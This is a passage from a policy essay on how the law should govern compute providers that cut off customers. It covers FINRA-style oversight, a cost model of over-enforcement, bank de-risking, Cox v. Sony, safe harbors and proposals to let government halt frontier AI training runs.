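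Customers would have a much stronger claim if Congress required every provider to honor a blacklist kept by an industry body. That body would then have a power similar to FINRA's power to expel members. Customers could argue that the body counts as government and owes them due process or, in the alternative, that it is private and an agency must control it. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts deciding whether a body is public or private consider factors such as whether Congress created it and whether the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

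Official approval of a private enforcer's rules can also give people a decision to challenge in court. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky ruled that the horseracing Authority's FTC-approved method of charging fees was arbitrary under the APA (Bloomberg Law, *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful*, 2026). Compute customers would not get the same benefit from BIS's approval of a private standard, because Congress has exempted most of BIS's export control work from APA review. To give them that benefit, Congress would have to restore APA review or assign the supervision to another agency.

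### What FINRA's system could offer

FINRA sends its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and has to approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. Compute providers could use a similar process for shared safety standards. At present, a provider can define "high-risk biological work" alone. Under the new process, Cedar Bio, the protein-design startup in case C, could comment on a proposed definition before a provider used it to close an account.

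The SEC inspects FINRA and can also inspect the brokerage firms that FINRA regulates, so it doesn't have to rely on FINRA's account of its own enforcement. If FINRA performs badly, the SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove directors or cancel FINRA's registration. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that the FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing Authority. A compute regulator would need similar powers, such as the power to take ownership decisions away from a provider that kept getting them wrong.

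When FINRA disciplines a firm, federal law requires it to bring specific charges, let the firm defend itself and explain in writing which rule the firm broke. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase it, which makes an appeal less risky. An appeal to the SEC normally suspends a fine while the case continues, but under FINRA's rules it did not suspend an expulsion.

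Compute customers need penalties suspended during an appeal more than they need many stages of appeal, because a startup that wins at the fourth stage after two years has probably already closed. A rule based on *Alpine* could let a provider pause a customer's access to chips immediately but require an official to review the case before the provider ended the contract or deleted the customer's files.

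The biggest difference is that FINRA does not run a brokerage, whereas Amazon and Google rent out chips, develop AI models and have invested heavily in Anthropic. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. If one of these companies judges a startup that competes with its investment to be too risky, its position is uncomfortably close to that of the big producers in *Carter Coal*.

A provider controls the chips, so it can't step aside when its own customer is involved. It could, however, disclose its investments to the regulator and let someone with no financial interest decide any contested termination. If an industry body decided these cases, its board would need independent members and members chosen by customers. The firms that FINRA disciplines belong to FINRA and vote for part of its board, but most compute customers would have no vote if only providers were members.

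Antitrust law is another reason to supervise a joint body closely. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut the private telephone wires they shared with Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member, and refused to tell him why when he asked. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law because it did this without giving Silver notice, reasons or a hearing. A later decision narrowed the reach of *Silver*, but cloud companies that secretly agreed to exclude a customer would still be taking a serious legal risk.

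### Why providers over-enforce

Even a well-designed review body would struggle if providers made too many mistakes, and a simple model shows why they might.

Suppose a provider is unsure whether a customer is one it may serve. Let p be the chance that the public rule prohibits the customer, L the loss from serving a prohibited customer, m the profit from the account, and w what the provider would have to pay for wrongly refusing a lawful customer. If the provider keeps the customer, it expects to gain m − pL. If it refuses, it expects to lose (1 − p)w. It therefore refuses when:

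pL > m + (1 − p)w

Rearranging this gives the level of suspicion at which refusal begins:

p = (m + w) ÷ (L + w)

The figures in the table are illustrative. The $2 million profit is roughly what a provider would make in a year from Alder's 1,000 chips at $3 an hour, if about 8% of the rent were profit. The $500 million covers a penalty and the loss of future chip supplies.

| Loss for serving a prohibited customer (L) | Profit (m) | Cost of wrongful refusal (w) | Provider refuses above this suspicion |
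| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | $2 million | $0 | 0.4% |
| $500 million | $2 million | $20 million | about 4.2% |
| $500 million | $20,000 | $0 | 0.004% |
| $20 million | $2 million | $0 | 10% |
| $20 million | $2 million | $20 million | 55% |

In the top row, the provider drops a customer that is 99% likely to be lawful, even if the provider is neither careless nor prejudiced. Adding a $20 million cost for wrongful refusals raises the threshold for refusal about tenfold, but the provider still refuses a customer that is 95% likely to be lawful.

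Providers can also investigate. If $50,000 of legal work would settle who owns Alder, the provider should normally pay for it to keep a $2 million profit. It would not spend $50,000 to keep a customer worth $20,000. The model therefore predicts that providers will investigate large customers and drop small ones without investigating.

The model leaves out the chance of getting caught. If BIS discovered only one violation in ten, the provider's expected loss from a violation would fall from $500 million to $50 million, and it would start refusing customers at a 4% chance of violation instead of 0.4%. A provider that thought enforcement was very unlikely might serve customers it strongly suspected.

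### Evidence from banks

Banks face a similar choice when they suspect money laundering. Closing one small business's account costs a bank almost nothing, while a serious failure can be very expensive. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to settle US cases over weak controls.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk in the previous few years. A similar share had limited or refused accounts for certain high-risk customers because those customers drew extra regulatory attention. In 2023 the Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor when banks dropped whole categories of customers, including small money-transfer businesses and charities working abroad. This fits the model's prediction about customers whose accounts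 are worth less than the cost of checking them.

The border banks most often said they had closed an account after reporting suspicious activity on it. Some of those customers were surely laundering money, so the number of closures does not show how many were mistakes. Customers also have trouble finding out whether their own closure was a mistake, because American law bars a bank from telling them it has filed such a report.

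President Trump's August 2025 order on fair banking directed regulators to remove "reputation risk" from the guidance they use to supervise banks, and to look for banks that had refused service because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. The bank regulators had already begun to drop reputation risk from their examinations, partly because of complaints that followed Operation Choke Point.

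In September 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said it would consider unlawful or politicized account closures when deciding banks' license applications. In October it and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to forbid their examiners from using reputation risk to criticize a bank or press it to close an account. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful businesses between 2020 and 2023, including oil, coal and firearms companies.

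In the model's terms, the order raised w for certain refusals and removed one small part of L. That should help a gun shop whose bank worried about bad publicity. It does much less for a charity sending money to Syria, because the bank still faces a huge penalty if the money reaches a sanctioned group. The OCC's findings concern bank policies, so they don't show how many customers would have kept their accounts under the new approach.

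The order also carries some danger, because a regulator that can punish a bank for dropping a customer can use that power to favor its political allies. A compute law that penalized companies for dropping customers would need the same protection against official pressure as one that penalized them for serving the wrong customer.

### Internet providers and copyright

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider for enforcing too little. Cox had kept serving customers whom the companies accused of pirating music. Over two years it received at least 163,148 notices and closed only 32 accounts for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded $1 billion in damages.

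Cox evidently didn't expect a verdict anywhere near that size, because the model would then predict many more disconnections. Companies respond to the penalty they expect, and their estimate can be badly wrong. The record industry could reasonably say that Cox's low estimate encouraged the company to ignore customers who repeatedly broke the law.

A federal appeals court threw out the damages but upheld Cox's liability for contributing to infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor offered a service tailored to it, as SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports. Continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing was not enough to make Cox liable. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but said the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability",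 according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

The decision should make some compute providers less worried about liability. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects that it will generally be harder to hold internet and AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. A provider now has less reason to drop a developer just because a publisher accuses the developer of training on pirated books.

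*Cox* doesn't help Alder's provider, because it concerned liability that courts had developed under copyright law. The export regulations impose their own duty, and their broad definition of knowledge still applies. Congress or BIS would have to change those rules if it wanted providers to worry less about doubtful customers.

### Safe harbors and penalties for refusal

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Many existing safe harbors protect companies that restrict or report people. Protecting every good-faith cut-off in this way would set w to zero and make over-enforcement worse. Brief protection for emergency action is reasonable, but lawful customers mostly need a safe harbor for providers that continue to serve them.

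Banking has a useful precedent. Since 2021, a law enforcement agency has been able to ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open, and regulators may not penalize the bank just for keeping it open. BIS could offer similar protection to Alder's provider. If the provider checked the company register, examined the sale documents and reported its remaining doubts to BIS, it could keep serving Alder until BIS answered.

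A front company could learn the checklist and prepare convincing papers. The safe harbor should therefore end as soon as BIS warns the provider about a particular customer, and it should never cover a provider that ignored evidence contradicting the customer's papers. BIS might also limit the customer's compute while it reviews a doubtful case. Some prohibited customers would still get through for a while, but the alternative is to refuse many more lawful ones.

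The size of that trade-off depends on how many customers look doubtful. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers like Alder, each with a 2% chance of being prohibited. If serving a prohibited customer would cost it $500 million and refusing a lawful one would cost nothing, it drops all 1,000, including about 980 lawful ones. If each wrongful refusal would cost $20 million, it keeps them all, including about 20 that the government wanted to stop. Better information would help the provider tell the two groups apart, while a penalty only changes how much risk it accepts. A quick answer from BIS is therefore probably more useful than a large fine.

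Penalties for unjustified refusal could still help if they targeted bad procedure. A provider that asked for Alder's sale documents and misread them in good faith should pay less than one that never reviewed the case. The amount should also reflect the customer's loss, since a $20 million fine over a 20-chip account would be far out of proportion.

Any such penalty should apply only when a provider blames a public rule for the cut-off. Cedar's provider could then keep its own policy against dangerous biology without having to convince a regulator that each decision was correct. A provider might avoid the penalty by calling every refusal a private business decision, which is another reason to require providers to report any public rule behind a cut-off.

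### Inspections, expiry dates and Congress

Inspections can make over-enforcement worse if inspectors look only at the customers a provider kept. They would then find violations but miss wrongful refusals, so a provider could make its record look cleaner by refusing anyone complicated. Inspectors should also audit a random sample of refusals. If the audits exposed bad ownership records, BIS could order every provider to stop relying on those records. Correcting the problem through individual appeals would take much longer.

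The officials who inspect providers should probably not also bring penalty cases. A provider will be more open about its wrongful refusals if the person reading its files isn't also collecting evidence for a fine. But inspectors would have to report deliberate violations to the officials who do bring penalty cases, or a provider could use an inspection to protect itself from penalties.

Sunset clauses make a rule expire unless someone renews it. They suit compute thresholds, which go out of date as chips get faster. A two-year limit would make BIS or Congress explain whether a threshold chosen for older chips still made sense.

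Export control law also shows how a sunset can fail. The main export control statute expired in 1994, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers for most of the period until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. A sunset for compute restrictions would therefore have to prevent an agency from reissuing the same rule under another power. It should also provide for customers who have already lost service, because a provider will not necessarily restore it when the rule expires.

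The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has argued that any system for restricting AI models should include disclosure, access to courts and congressional overrides. Overrides are difficult to design because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress could not cancel an executive decision by itself. Both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it and has reason to do so if it cancels the administration's own policy.

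Congress would do better to require its approval in advance. For example, it could let BIS impose an urgent restriction for six months and require a new statute for anything longer. Members of Congress would then have to vote to keep the restriction, which would otherwise expire. However, a useful restriction could lapse because of an unrelated political fight. Congress is also badly placed to settle individual cases, such as who owns Alder.

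### Who could stop a training run?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much stronger public power, arguing in June 2026 that transparency laws and chip export controls were no longer enough given the risks of models such as Mythos. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government to be able to block deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against overly broad regulatory power.

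Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but he outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. AI labs would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

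Under this plan, the government would decide and the evaluators would supply evidence, which fits *Consumers' Research* well. Other proposals use outside evaluators differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would license outside organizations to assess the safety practices of very large AI developers. If Congress let such an organization stop a training run by itself, a developer could bring a private nondelegation challenge much like Alpine's.

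The government's decision also needs review. The Institute for Law & AI has criticized the use of older legal powers that Congress did not design for advanced AI and that give the affected company no due process. A new law could fix this by requiring written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge who can see the classified evidence. It should also make each order expire unless the agency renews it on current evidence. Judges usually defer heavily to the government on national security, so a panel with technical expertise might catch mistakes that a court would miss.

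If testers find that a model in training can already carry out serious cyberattacks, another month of training could make it more dangerous, which is a reason to act before a full hearing. But the evidence will sometimes be a forecast of what the model might do later, and experts can disagree about such forecasts in good faith. A temporary order would therefore be easier to justify than an indefinite one.

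David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could benefit if the government stopped a competitor's training run. It would also be subject to the same power, and its dispute with the Pentagon gives it reason to fear how officials might use it. Neither point settles whether the plan is good, but both are reasons to keep the decision to stop a run away from companies with a stake in the result and from officials who buy AI from the companies involved.

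Amodei's plan places the duties on the labs, but compute providers could still have a limited role, such as confirming that a run had stopped or carrying out an order that a lab refused to obey. They should not decide which runs are too risky, because Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and would be judging its competitors. Google and some other developers also train models in their own data centers, so there may be no separate provider.

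An agency's order to a provider would have to be precise. A provider told only that a lab's training was "unsafe" might close the whole account, cutting off the chips the lab used to serve hospitals or test its own models for dangerous behavior. The agency should identify the training run, say what has to stop and confirm in writing that the provider may keep providing all other services to the lab. The lab should get a copy at the same time, so that it knows which agency made the decision and where to appeal.
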